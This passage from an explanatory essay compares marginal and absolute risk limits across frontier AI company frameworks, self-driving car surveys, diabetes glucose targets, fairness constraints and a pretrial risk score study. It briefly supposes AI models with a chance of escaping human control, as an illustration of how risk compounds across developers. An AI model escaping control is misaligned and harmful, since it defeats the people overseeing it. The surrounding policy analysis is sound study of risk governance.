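*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that companies should state the increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. It supports marginal thresholds where AI worsens an existing risk, such as cyberattacks, but notes that the right baseline is unclear for many risks. It also remains open whether the baseline includes the company's own earlier models. If it does, the company is measuring new models against a baseline that its own models helped set.

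OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks both mix fixed and moving baselines. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets new legal requirements. The framework has three tiers of risk from biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the second tier if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with "tools available in 2021", a baseline that stays fixed as new chatbots come out.

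OpenAI's safeguard rules allow the point of comparison to change. The marginal-risk section of its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with a high or critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI still applied this framework in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* classed its Astra model as the first to reach the critical level for cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had announced that the framework would change, without mentioning the marginal-risk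 section.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 from July, has a similar combination. One threshold concerns teams that could use a model to develop new chemical or biological weapons without recruiting rare experts. A footnote sets the baseline for this threshold as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Another threshold, for AI that automates AI research, is met if the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress, plausibly due to automation, at double the fastest rate it saw before AI contributed much to the work. Because the second condition uses that earlier rate, an acceleration doesn't become the normal pace against which the company measures the next one.

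The decision to go ahead with a model can depend on competitors. The policy defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that the risks from Anthropic's systems are lower "keeping in mind the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If the company considers the industry's absolute risk high and relies partly on this argument, its published risk report must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors and explain how the comparison affected the decision. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, must approve the report. Anthropic also commits to saying when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if their marginal contribution is small.

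### Can marginal risk ratchet upwards?

Critics say that comparisons with a baseline let total risk rise while each company behaves reasonably by its own standard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers use different baselines, and that baselines that shift over time can hide a rise in absolute risk across the industry.

Williams and colleagues describe two ways safeguards can weaken across the industry. In a "race to the bottom", one developer drops its safeguards and others quickly follow. In a "boiling frog" process, many companies each reduce their safeguards slightly, and nobody notices the total reduction.

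They also doubt that a company can establish the facts it needs: that a rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully add to total risk. Companies do not publish all their safeguards, and they struggle to evaluate even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in 2025, it was still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them.

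Even with perfect information, the last condition often fails. A terrorist may not know about the rival's unprotected model, may find it hard to switch, or may get more from using both models than from either alone. Accidents such as bad medical advice increase with the number of users, so a second careless company harms additional people. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is nearly 2%.

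Some definitions also have a logical gap. Williams and colleagues quote Meta's framework of February 2025, under which a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur "without this particular model". Once two models can each make the catastrophe possible, neither meets that definition. Courts have faced the same problem in asbestos cases. In the paper's example, a man has worked in five mines, and exposure in any two would have made him ill. He would still have fallen ill if any one of the mines had not exposed him, but some courts hold all five liable. A counterfactual harm test like the one for the lorry would also clear each mine if the baseline held the other mines' behaviour fixed.

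*marginal risk is bs*, a blog post, argues that a developer whose next model would add too much marginal risk can move at the same overall speed in smaller steps, each of which passes. If ten companies each add 1% a month, the total rises by about 10% a month. The post suggests that a limit on the rate of increase would be more sensible but identifies nobody who has proposed one. Such a limit would be a version of the total allowance above, but someone would also have to divide it among competitors.

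Commenters objected that people work at these companies because they expect their participation to improve the odds of a good outcome, and that the post misses this. The reply was that the post criticizes the use of marginal risk as an official standard, regardless of what individuals believe.

Another commenter challenged the post's estimate that one developer's marginal risk would be a third to a tenth of the total. In the commenter's example, each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and the first such AI has a 90% chance of being misaligned and doing so. The chance of catastrophe is 86.4% with two developers and 89.3% with three, so the third adds less than 3 percentage points. The arithmetic is right, and the post conceded that its estimate was too simple. But the example also shows how marginal risk can mislead, since the third developer's contribution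 looks small only because the other two have already made catastrophe likely.

Anthropic argues in its defence that an absolute commitment by one company does not control total risk either. In its earlier policy, it promised to reduce its models' risk to acceptable levels whatever others did. In the current policy, it argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen. If it instead has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it promises to delay development until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

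Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the main change in the policy is that Anthropic no longer commits to withholding potentially unsafe models if someone else releases such models first. He credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly, but objects that people had relied on the old promise and that dropping it makes future coordination between companies and governments harder.

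OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the other developer partly prevents a race to the bottom. Two companies that both follow it cannot keep undercutting each other, because the condition does not let the one with weaker safeguards lower them further. But if a third company ignores the rule, both can still lower their safeguards to just above that company's level. The condition also compares safeguards rather than total harm, so it does not address risks that grow with the number of models or users.

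A fixed baseline would show the rise in total risk, but a single company could not use it to decide what to do about models that others have already released. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce aggregate risk before it becomes unacceptably high. To do that, someone has to decide what level of risk is unacceptable, and comparisons with existing models cannot settle that question.

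## How are absolute limits drawn from user studies and stakeholder judgement?

One way to decide what risk is acceptable is to look at the risks people already live with. Chauncey Starr argued in 1969 that society has roughly balanced the risks and benefits of its existing technologies. On this view, a new technology is acceptable if it is no riskier than an old one with similar benefits, which is a relative limit with zero slack. The alternative, as Liu, Wang and Vincent explain in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, is to ask people what risk they would accept. Developers and regulators can ask the general public, experts, or the people a system affects.

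### Asking the public how many deaths are acceptable

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China, whom Insurance Journal (2018) describes as a convenience sample of residents of Tianjin. Liu, Wang and Vincent later added 549 people in South Korea. The survey worked like this:

1. Respondents read figures for road deaths and injuries in their own country, in the United States and worldwide.
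2. About half of them, chosen at random, answered questions about human-driven cars. The others answered about self-driving cars and read that these would handle all daily transport in the future.
3. Each person rated a series of death rates, from 1 in 1,000 people per year to 1 in 10 million, as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept".
4. For each rate, the researchers calculated the share of people who chose one of the two favourable answers.
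5. They fitted a curve to these shares and read off the death rate that a given share of people would accept.

The table shows the results for deaths, per million people per year.

| | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Actual road deaths | 85 | 188 |
| Accepted by half, human-driven cars | 10 | 2.1 |
| Accepted by half, self-driving cars | 2.2 | 0.5 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that people want self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. This ratio compares two sets of respondents' answers, neither of which matches the actual death rate, so it would be a mistake to apply it to that rate. Dividing South Korea's actual rate by 4.5 would give a limit of about 19 deaths per million, over eight times what half the respondents accepted. In China, the same calculation would give about 42 deaths per million, roughly 84 times what half the respondents accepted. The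 researchers report both results, as a "tolerable" level and a much stricter "broadly acceptable" one, and say their scheme is not meant for immediate use in regulation.

The limit also depends on choices the respondents did not make. The researchers counted "hard to accept" as a rejection, but someone who finds a risk hard to accept may still put up with it. The figure of one half is also a choice, and it leaves the other half of the population facing a risk they reject.

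Some checks supported the findings. The comparison between human and self-driving cars was similar when the Chinese respondents rated deaths per kilometre travelled. In a follow-up, 120 young Koreans considered a ride in a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver. They rated the acceptability of the risk at 4.61 out of 10, almost the same as the 4.62 another group gave a taxi with an average human driver. But the researchers tested no multiple between one and five, so a smaller one might also have made the two taxis about equally acceptable. They also acknowledge that people struggle to interpret very small numbers, which matters here because the answers range down to 1 in 10 million.

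### Have people got used to the current harm?

People who have lived with a harm for years may call it acceptable only because they are used to it. A limit based on their answers would then indirectly copy the status quo. Most respondents in these surveys rejected the death rate that human drivers cause, so they were not simply endorsing the status quo. Liu and colleagues suggest that people tolerate more risk on the road than they say is acceptable because they need to travel.

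However, the respondents had just read the casualty figures, which most people do not know. In December 2024 the consultancy DG Cities asked 1,000 people in the UK how many people were killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023. Suraci reports in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* that 92% guessed too low. The average guess was 11,402, and the official figure was 29,711. People who are content with today's roads may therefore believe that the roads cause less harm than they do.

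There is also some evidence that people come to see familiar risks as normal. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (Rafe and Das, 2026) cites survey research by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety in which drivers who took more risks tended to regard those risks as normal, while more careful drivers worried more about other people's driving. This is only a correlation, and people may instead speed because they already think speeding is fine.

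A partial remedy is to include people who bear the risk without getting the benefit. Rafe and Das also cite a study in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated vehicles more favourably than regular drivers did. A survey of drivers alone could therefore produce a different limit from a survey of everyone who uses the road.

### Absolute-looking answers with a baseline inside

Many surveys ask for a comparison with human drivers instead of a number of deaths. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) asked 1,745 Americans how safe a car would have to be before they would ride in it. Half the sample considered a self-driving car, and the other half considered a human driver from a ride-sharing company. They answered on a slider from 0% (as many accidents as the average driver) to 100% (no accidents). Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than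 the average driver.

The limit implied by an answer such as "75% safer" depends on how well people drive. If the average driver has 2 crashes per million miles, the limit is 0.5. If phone use raises the average to 3, the same answer implies a limit of 0.75, even though no respondent has become more tolerant of crashes.

The baseline can also influence an absolute limit set in a car's software. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes a planner with a numerical setting for the maximum acceptable risk. The paper suggests the safety of today's human drivers as a first indication of what the number should be, but adds that public acceptance will require a significantly higher level of safety.

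Respondents also compare the car with themselves. Shariff and colleagues asked what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like the respondent, and the median answer was 66%. People who rated their own driving more highly demanded more of self-driving cars. In a later experiment with 1,925 people, the researchers told half of them that most people overrate their own abilities. This lowered their average rating of their own driving from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They also demanded less of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars did not change significantly, so there may be other reasons for those high demands, such as distrust of machines.

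The choice of scale also matters. In the second and third studies, respondents gave a percentile, such as "safer than 75% of drivers", instead of a reduction in accidents, and the two can differ a lot. In the earlier example, careful drivers have 1 crash per million miles, reckless ones have 11 and the average is 2. A car with 0.9 crashes per million miles is safer than every driver on the road but has only 55% fewer crashes than average. It would satisfy respondents who asked for "safer than 75% of drivers" but not those who asked for "75% fewer crashes". Shariff and colleagues suspect that many people in their first study treated the slider as a percentile anyway.

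The UK survey used a "competent and careful" driver as the comparison and described the levels of safety in words. About 37% of respondents would use an automated vehicle as safe as such a driver, 57% one that was slightly safer, and three-quarters one that was much safer. These figures suggest more willingness than the American ones, even though a careful driver is a stricter comparison than an average one. The two surveys differ in country, year and wording, so it is unclear from them how much of the gap is due to framing.

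Most of these questions ask what people would ride in, not what they would allow on the road. Pedestrians, unlike passengers, cannot opt out of exposure to these cars. A strict limit can also lead to more deaths by keeping human drivers at the wheel for longer. Shariff and colleagues cite a RAND Corporation estimate that introducing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver, rather than waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. Liu and colleagues reply that crashes involving early models could put the public off and delay adoption.

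A second DG Cities survey, from February 2025, asked more directly what people would permit. Support for the widespread introduction of automated vehicles was nearly twice as high if they would reduce deaths and serious injuries by 10% as it was if they would make no difference. But a respondent with the average misconception about current casualties would have pictured a fall from about 11,400 to 10,300, when the real result would be about 26,700. Giving people the current figures first would prevent this, but respondents might then anchor on those figures.

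### Expert consensus: the blood sugar targets

Experts can use evidence about harm that the public lacks. In *Clinical Targets for Continuous Glucose Monitoring Data Interpretation*, Battelino, Danne and colleagues (2019) set out international targets for people with diabetes who wear a sensor that tracks their blood sugar. The targets limit the share of time spent at each blood sugar level.

| Blood sugar (mg/dL) | Most adults with diabetes | Older or high-risk adults |
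|---|---|---|
| Below 54 | under 1% | – |
| Below 70 | under 4% | under 1% |
| 70 to 180 | over 70% | over 50% |
| Above 180 | under 25% | – |
| Above 250 | under 5% | under 10% |

A diabetes technology congress convened the panel of doctors, researchers and people with diabetes in February 2019. Subgroups reviewed the evidence for different groups of patients and proposed targets, and then the full panel voted.

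No long-term trial had tested how these measures relate to patients' health. The panel relied partly on new analyses of an older trial, in which each 10% reduction in time between 70 and 180 was associated with a 64% higher rate of worsening eye disease. Readings below 70 were associated with a higher risk of severe low blood sugar. These results show that less time below 70 is better, but they do not show why the limit should be 4% rather than 3% or 5%.

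In setting the targets for type 1 diabetes, the panel also considered what patients could achieve with hybrid closed-loop devices, which adjust insulin automatically from sensor readings. The first such device had recently come onto the market. So these targets also include a baseline, but it is the best treatment available in 2019 rather than each patient's current treatment. If devices improve, the 4% limit may become too lenient.

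Many patients still cannot meet the targets. *Effect of nationwide reimbursement of real-time continuous glucose monitoring* followed children with type 1 diabetes. The share who met the target for time below 70 rose from 27% at the start to 42% after two years. At two years, only 26% met the target for time between 70 and 180. If no available treatment could satisfy a limit, a learning algorithm with that limit would give up everything else to reduce low blood sugar.

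The panel recommends personalising the targets and approaching them in small steps. Low blood sugar is especially dangerous for older people, so the panel cut their allowed time below 70 from 4% to 1%. To make room for this stricter limit, it lowered their required time between 70 and 180 from 70% to 50%.

Nine drug and device companies helped fund the meeting, and many panel members had financial ties to the industry. Makers of closed-loop devices gain from targets that their products help patients reach, though this does not show that the targets are wrong. The targets have since become widely accepted. A Japanese expert group's *Consensus statement on novel glucose-related metrics obtained through advanced medical devices* lists time in, above and below range among the default measures.

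### From a clinical target to a harm budget

The target for low blood sugar fits easily into a CMDP. Each minute below 70 counts as 1 toward a daily budget of 57.6 minutes, or 4% of the day. The reward could be time between 70 and 180. This matches the panel's advice to reduce time with low blood sugar to its target first and then work on the rest. The budget has to apply to each patient separately, because a few people could have long spells below 70 even if the average is within budget. The second target, for time below 54, is also needed because a minute at 45 would otherwise count the same as a minute at 69.

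For a patient who now spends 8% of the time below 70, this clinical target allows only half that time. A relative limit with zero slack, like the one in the Seldonian insulin experiment, would allow the full 8%. For a patient already at 2%, the relative limit is stricter, because the clinical target would allow a new policy to double the time below 70.

Research on automated dosing does not always use the targets this directly. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) trains dosing policies on simulated patients and treats readings below 70 or above 180 as failures, in line with the clinical range. However, its algorithms limit a score that combines predicted risk with penalties for intervening too often. The researchers checked that this score moves with clinical measures, but a 4% limit on the score is not equivalent to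 a 4% limit on a clinical measure, so someone still has to work out which limit on the score corresponds to the clinical target.

They also found that policies that met their limits in training often broke safety requirements on new patients. To address this, they added a check that runs while the policy is in use. It predicts the patient's blood sugar after each proposed action and discourages actions that would take it below 80, leaving a margin of 10 for prediction errors. This raised time in range by 13–14% for two widely used algorithms. A limit that makes clinical sense may therefore need to be stricter in the software that enforces it.

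### Working out a limit from people's trade-offs

Most applications have neither a clinical scale nor an expert panel, but metric elicitation can get a limit from users by having them choose between pairs of outcomes. This avoids asking them how many interruptions a week they would tolerate, which they cannot answer well without knowing what they would get in return.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a user of the reminder assistant now gets 1.0 unwanted interruptions a week. A researcher offers a trade in which the user gets one more interruption over the next ten weeks and finishes some extra tasks in return. The user accepts the trade for 2 extra tasks and refuses it for 1. The researcher then tries 1.5, which the user accepts, and 1.25, where the user cannot decide. At this rate of interruptions, 1.25 extra tasks therefore just offset one more interruption for this user.

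The researcher repeats the questions at other interruption rates. If interruptions become more annoying as they add up, the user might require about 0.6 more finished tasks to accept one more interruption at 0.5 a week, and 2.5 more at 2.0 a week. In the two-rule example from the first section, each extra interruption between 0.6 and 3.0 a week brings 1.25 more finished tasks. Above 1.0 interruptions a week, the user would require more than that, so the limit is 1.0.

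This limit depends on what the new assistant can do, regardless of what the old one did. If better software finished 2.5 tasks per extra interruption, the same answers would give a limit of 2.0. The developer therefore has to recalculate the limit when the technology changes, even if users' preferences stay the same.

Habituation can also affect these choices, because someone who has had two interruptions a week for a year may barely notice one more. To check for this, a developer could randomly assign users to different interruption rates for a few weeks before asking the questions. If the groups answer differently, their answers partly reflect what they are used to. The test wouldn't show which group's answers are right.

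The method only works for harms that people can picture. Users can weigh an interruption against a finished task, but they cannot say whether a chatbot's expected cost should be −4 or −3.75, because those numbers come from a learned score with an arbitrary zero. For such systems, the questions have to be concrete, such as how many harmful answers in 1,000 would be too many.

### A public deliberation, step by step

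The UK government tried a more open-ended form of participation for its standard for automated vehicles, the "careful and competent" driver. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and the area around Acle, a village in Norfolk. Drivers and non-drivers met separately in each place. The procedure was:

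1. About a week before the workshop, participants filled in an online survey about the standard.
2. At the workshop, they discussed their own experience of the roads, watched a video about automated vehicles and questioned an expert.
3. Facilitators introduced the standard.
4. Participants sorted driving scenarios in groups, worked through an imagined trip to hospital and ranked kinds of safety evidence.
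5. About a week afterwards, they filled in a second survey.

The share of participants who called the careful and competent driver standard a reasonable benchmark rose from 38% before the workshops to 73% afterwards. They may have understood the standard better, or the way facilitators presented it may have influenced them. Support grew when facilitators used a graph to show that a careful and competent driver is better than the average one, and most participants rejected the average driver as a benchmark. The study had no comparison group that saw a different presentation, so it is unclear how much better understanding or the presentation contributed to the increase.

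Participants agreed on the wording of the standard but disagreed about how high it was. In one workshop, some thought it should mean the top 5% of drivers, while another thought half of all drivers already met it. Participants mostly described good driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, and knew little about collision rates, so their answers don't give a regulator a number to use as a limit. The report recommends turning the standard into concrete, measurable criteria and testing the wording on a representative sample.

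The results depended on who took part. Most participants who drove thought that most UK drivers were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. Seeing casualty figures mostly reinforced what people already believed, though some rural non-drivers changed their minds and decided that most drivers were not careful. Rural non-drivers were also the hardest to recruit, because the journey to the venue put people off. Consultations can easily miss people like them, who share the roads with cars but do not drive.

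Non-driving participants in Leicester said they would demand much more proof of safety before automated vehicles arrived than once the vehicles were familiar, and compared this to the way people now trust planes. A driver in the same city worried that companies would start with high standards and lower them over the years. If both are right, a regulator that consults the public again in ten years might get a more lenient answer even if the vehicles are no safer.

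## Does anchoring to the status quo entrench existing harms?

A rule that a new policy may cause no more harm than the old one still allows it to cause less. Existing harm can nevertheless persist under such a rule, in five ways:

- Level: once the policy meets the limit, the constraint asks for no further reduction.
- Allowance: a more harmful baseline earns a looser limit.
- Distribution: an average can stay the same while harm moves from one group to another.
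- Data: cautious methods keep the old policy for people the log rarely covers.
- Definition: the measure of harm may count any departure from custom as harmful.

### No pressure below the limit

The multiplier on a harm constraint falls to zero while the policy stays below the harm limit, so training stops penalizing further harm. This is why the loosest limits in the Llama threshold sweep had no effect.

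A limit set at the current level of harm can leave a lot of avoidable harm in place, even if harm never rises. Suppose the current reminder assistant finishes 11 tasks a week and causes 2.0 unwanted interruptions. The developer can mix a cautious rule (10 tasks, 0.6 interruptions) with a pushy one (13 tasks, 3.0 interruptions). Under a limit of 2.0 interruptions, the most productive mixture finishes 11.75 tasks and still causes 2.0 interruptions. Another mixture would finish the same 11 tasks as today with only 1.4 interruptions, a cut of 30%. The relative limit allows both mixtures, and an agent that maximises tasks will choose the first.

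### Looser limits for worse baselines

A percentage slack gives the most harmful systems the largest allowance for further harm, and limits fitted to each starting model or each unconstrained robot do the same. The same problem arises in pollution regulation under grandfathering. In an emissions trading scheme, a firm needs a permit for every ton it emits, and grandfathering gives it free permits in proportion to its past emissions. If two factories make the same amount of steel, but one emits 100 tons a year and the other has already cut its emissions to 50, permits for 90% of past emissions would give the dirtier factory 90 and the cleaner one 45. A firm that expects such a scheme also has a reason to delay its cuts until regulators have recorded its baseline. A developer whose next limit will depend on its current system's measured harm has the same reason to delay reducing that harm.

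Harm budgets have neither the fixed total nor the tradable permits that make grandfathering tolerable in a trading scheme. In the factory example, the total is fixed at 135 permits, and firms can sell the ones they do not need. If the dirty factory cuts its emissions to 60 tons, it can sell 30 permits, so it gains from every ton it avoids. Total emissions still fall, and the unfairness lies mainly in who receives the valuable permits. A developer with a budget of 6.6 interruptions gains nothing by using only 4.0, and no cap limits the total across all assistants.

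The European Union initially gave away most permits in its emissions trading scheme, largely on the basis of past emissions. It later moved towards auctions and benchmarks based on the most efficient plants making each product. A harm budget based on the least harmful assistants that do the same job would give two developers the same limit, regardless of how much harm their earlier products caused.

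### Harm that moves between groups

Suppose 80% of the assistant's users work during the day and 20% work night shifts. Night-shift workers get more unwanted interruptions because many reminders arrive while they sleep. The developer considers three replacements:

| Policy | Day workers | Night-shift workers | Average | Average no worse? | Every group no worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 1.5 | 4.0 | 2.00 | – | – |
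| A | 0.9 | 6.0 | 1.92 | Yes | No |
| B | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.58 | Yes | No |
| C | 1.4 | 3.8 | 1.88 | Yes | Yes |

A limit on average harm allows all three policies, including A, which raises interruptions for night-shift workers by half. Requiring that no group become worse off rules out A. But it also rules out B, because day workers would get one extra interruption every ten weeks, even though B cuts total harm by 21% and almost closes the gap between the groups. That leaves only C, which barely changes anything for the people who suffer most.

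Allowing a little slack for each group solves the problem in this example. With 10% slack, day workers may get up to 1.65 interruptions and night-shift workers up to 4.4, so B passes and A still fails. However, a percentage allows more additional harm to the group that is already worse off (0.4 interruptions against 0.15). B also passes with an additive slack of 0.1 interruptions for each group, which avoids this disparity.

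Fairness researchers have good reasons to want a rule that protects every group. Many fairness constraints look only at the gap between groups, and a system can close a gap by treating someone worse. An assistant that interrupted everyone 4.0 times a week would have no gap. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2019) shows that tightening a fairness constraint can lead to an outcome that is worse for some people and better for nobody than a seemingly "less fair" alternative. A constraint can also hurt the group it is meant to help. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) describes work in which a fairness rule pushes a bank to lend to members of a disadvantaged group who are likely to default. The defaults then lower the group's average credit score.

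Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, therefore add a no-harm condition to the usual fairness measures. If $R_a(h)$ is the average error of classifier $h$ on group $a$, they require

$$R_a(h) \le R_a(h_b) \quad \text{for every group } a,$$

where $h_b$ is a baseline classifier trained only for accuracy. They sort candidates by how they compare with this baseline. Candidates that are better for both groups are "optimal". Those that help the disadvantaged group at some cost to the advantaged one are "sub-optimal", and the procedure considers them only if no optimal candidate exists. Applied to the assistant, this procedure would choose C over B, although B causes 16% less harm in total.

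*Fairness With Minimal Harm* (2019) defines harm differently, and its method would select B. The method considers only classifiers on the Pareto front, which are those that cannot be improved for one group without becoming worse for another, and selects the one with the smallest gap between groups. If A, B and C are the only options, all three are on the front, and B has by far the smallest gap. This definition needs no baseline, so the harm a group suffers today doesn't influence the choice. However, it also doesn't protect day workers from becoming worse off than they are now.

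How often a no-harm rule blocks a useful reform depends on the available alternatives. Tan and colleagues found that many specialised fairness methods did not reliably beat a well-tuned baseline on seven image datasets. But one simple technique, training on altered copies of the images, consistently narrowed gaps without reducing accuracy, so a reform of this kind can satisfy the rule. The choice of baseline also matters, because almost any competent method does no harm relative to a weak baseline. Tan and colleagues criticise earlier studies for comparing new methods with poorly trained baselines. They used the conventional model that came closest to giving each group its best observed accuracy.

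### A pretrial risk score

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the person can go home before trial and on what terms. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the main choice is between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail. The county uses the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores the risk that an arrestee will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation, which the judge may reject.

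Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, looked for scoring rules that would improve on the existing ones, or at least do no worse. Their clearest results concern the violence score, which adds up points and flags anyone with at least 4. For example, under the points listed in an earlier version of the paper (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021), a 30-year-old arrested for a violent offence (2 points) who has another charge pending (1) and a previous conviction (1) reaches 4. The formula then automatically recommends cash bail and the strictest supervision.

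The data came from a randomised trial with a single judge. The researchers calculated the PSA in 1,891 cases and showed it to the judge in 948 of them, chosen at random. The trial varied whether the judge saw the PSA, but not what the PSA recommended. Everyone with 4 or more points had a flag and nobody else did, so the data contain no one with 5 points and no flag. Importance sampling cannot evaluate a different threshold here because it would divide by a probability of zero.

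The method works around this gap in four steps:

1. For each number of points, estimate how much showing the PSA changed the rate of violent crime.
2. Assume that this effect changes only gradually as the points rise. This gives a range for effects that nobody observed, such as the effect of leaving someone with 5 points unflagged.
3. Set a price for each outcome. A flag costs 1, which stands for the public expense of detention and its effects on arrestees and their communities. A violent crime costs $u$.
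4. For every possible threshold, calculate the improvement over the current rule under the least favourable effects in the range, and choose the threshold with the largest result.

In symbols, the chosen rule solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \bigl[\,V(\pi, m) - V(\pi_b)\,\bigr],$$

where $V$ is the average value of the outcomes after subtracting these costs and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of effects that fit the data and the assumption. The current rule $\pi_b$ is one of the candidates, and its improvement over itself is exactly zero. The best candidate's worst-case improvement therefore cannot be negative. This guarantee fails if the assumption in step 2 is wrong, and the researchers also accepted a fairly high risk of error from sampling by working at 80% confidence.

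When a violent crime is treated as up to 7 times as bad as a flag, the method raises the threshold from 4 to at least 6, even under the most cautious version of the assumption tested. A threshold of 6 would flag 95% fewer people. Such a large change passes the test because, in the trial, showing the judge the PSA had no meaningful effect on violent crime except among arrestees with 6 points. Among those with more than 4 points, it raised the use of cash bail by over 30 percentage points, yet violent crime did not fall correspondingly among people with 5 points.

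Anchoring to the existing rule therefore did not preserve it in this case, though it did when violent crime was given more weight relative to flags. Under an intermediate version of the assumption, the threshold returns to 4 once a violent crime counts 13 times as much as a flag. At that weight, one additional violent crime for every 13 people no longer flagged would cancel the benefit of flagging fewer people, and the data could not rule out an increase that large.

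So a guarantee that sounds purely relative depends on an absolute judgement about how bad a violent crime is compared with a flag. Ben-Michael and colleagues leave this judgement to policymakers and the communities affected, but they cite a survey in which half the respondents considered being assaulted as bad as between 5 days and 6 months in detention. If a flag meant one month in detention, a violent crime would be between one-sixth and 6 times as bad as a flag, and any value in that range would change the rule. However, a flag is only a warning to the judge, so a higher value may be more appropriate.

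### What the existing rule contained

The baseline rule was harsher than the judge. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the two using interim data from the same trial. In the 943 cases where the judge did not see the PSA, the PSA recommended cash bail 36.5% of the time, and the judge imposed it 25.2% of the time. The PSA was harsher in 195 of the 284 cases where the two differed. Following the PSA automatically would have led to more cash bail for people who would have stayed out of trouble if released. Showing the PSA to the judge did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy.

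An earlier analysis of preliminary data, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also suggested that the recommendations may be too severe unless a county considers missed court dates and new crimes very harmful. It found signs that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men with high scores, which widened an existing gap between the sexes. The PSA had no substantial effect on racial differences in the judge's decisions.

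A new rule can pass a "no worse than the PSA" test while keeping all of this. Someone who is needlessly recommended for cash bail under both rules counts as unharmed by the change. In the earlier version of their paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues also note that their guarantee applies to the average, so outcomes could still be worse for some subgroups. They suggest that guaranteeing safety for every subgroup would be fairer but might reduce the overall gains, the same dilemma as choosing between policies B and C.

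If the baseline had been the judge without the PSA, the comparison would have started from 25% cash bail. But the PSA only advises the judge, so a county cannot swap one for the other. The county can change the advice or stop giving it, and the judge's response determines what happens to the arrestee. When Ben-Michael and colleagues assigned the cost to the judge's bail decisions instead of to the flag, the results became too uncertain to support any change.

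### Missing data that protect the old policy

The other parts of the PSA did not change. The scores for missed court dates and new crimes each have six levels, and the old formula rarely or never gave people with the same characteristics different levels. For the choice between a signature bond and cash bail, some comparisons were possible in principle, but only three people in the data scored 3 for new crimes and had a recommendation of cash bail. Once the method allowed for statistical uncertainty, it returned the existing rules in almost every setting. Ben-Michael and colleagues attribute this mainly to "a strong bias toward the status quo" in their worst-case criterion. They add that a lack of strong evidence for change does not mean the existing rules are desirable.

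This is the best-documented of the five routes, and more data of the same kind would not always remove it, because a rule that always treats the same people the same way produces no evidence about the alternatives. The old rule's design determines which improvements anyone can discover. The insulin algorithm described earlier avoided this problem because the patient's settings varied at random from day to day. A county could similarly vary the flag at random for arrestees with 4 or 5 points and leave the decision to the judge, although deliberately giving similar people different recommendations raises its own ethical questions.

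Methods that copy the baseline where samples are few, such as SPIBB, can exclude particular groups from improvements. Suppose the assistant's log contains plenty of day workers but too few night-shift workers to reach the sample threshold. A new policy might then reduce interruptions for day workers from 1.5 to 1.0 and leave night-shift workers at 4.0. Neither group is worse off, but the gap between them has grown from 2.5 to 3.0.

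Testing each group separately prevents a policy from helping one group at another's expense, but it makes the shortage of data worse. Night-shift workers are a fifth of users, so measuring the policy's effect on them takes five times as many users in total as measuring the average effect with the same precision. If the developer keeps the old policy for any group without a clear result, the smallest groups will wait longest for an improvement.

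### When custom defines harm

The routes described so far measure harm independently of the old policy. The sepsis study described earlier did not, because it penalised treatments that clinicians rarely used. A treatment was penalised until clinicians had used it often enough, so a successful clinical trial elsewhere would not have removed the penalty. A KL penalty in language-model training has a similar effect, since a helpful departure from the reference model can be penalised as much as a harmful one. A penalty that shrank as evidence from any source accumulated about an unusual action would still discourage untested actions but remove most of this bias toward existing practice.

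### Is the status quo a neutral starting point?

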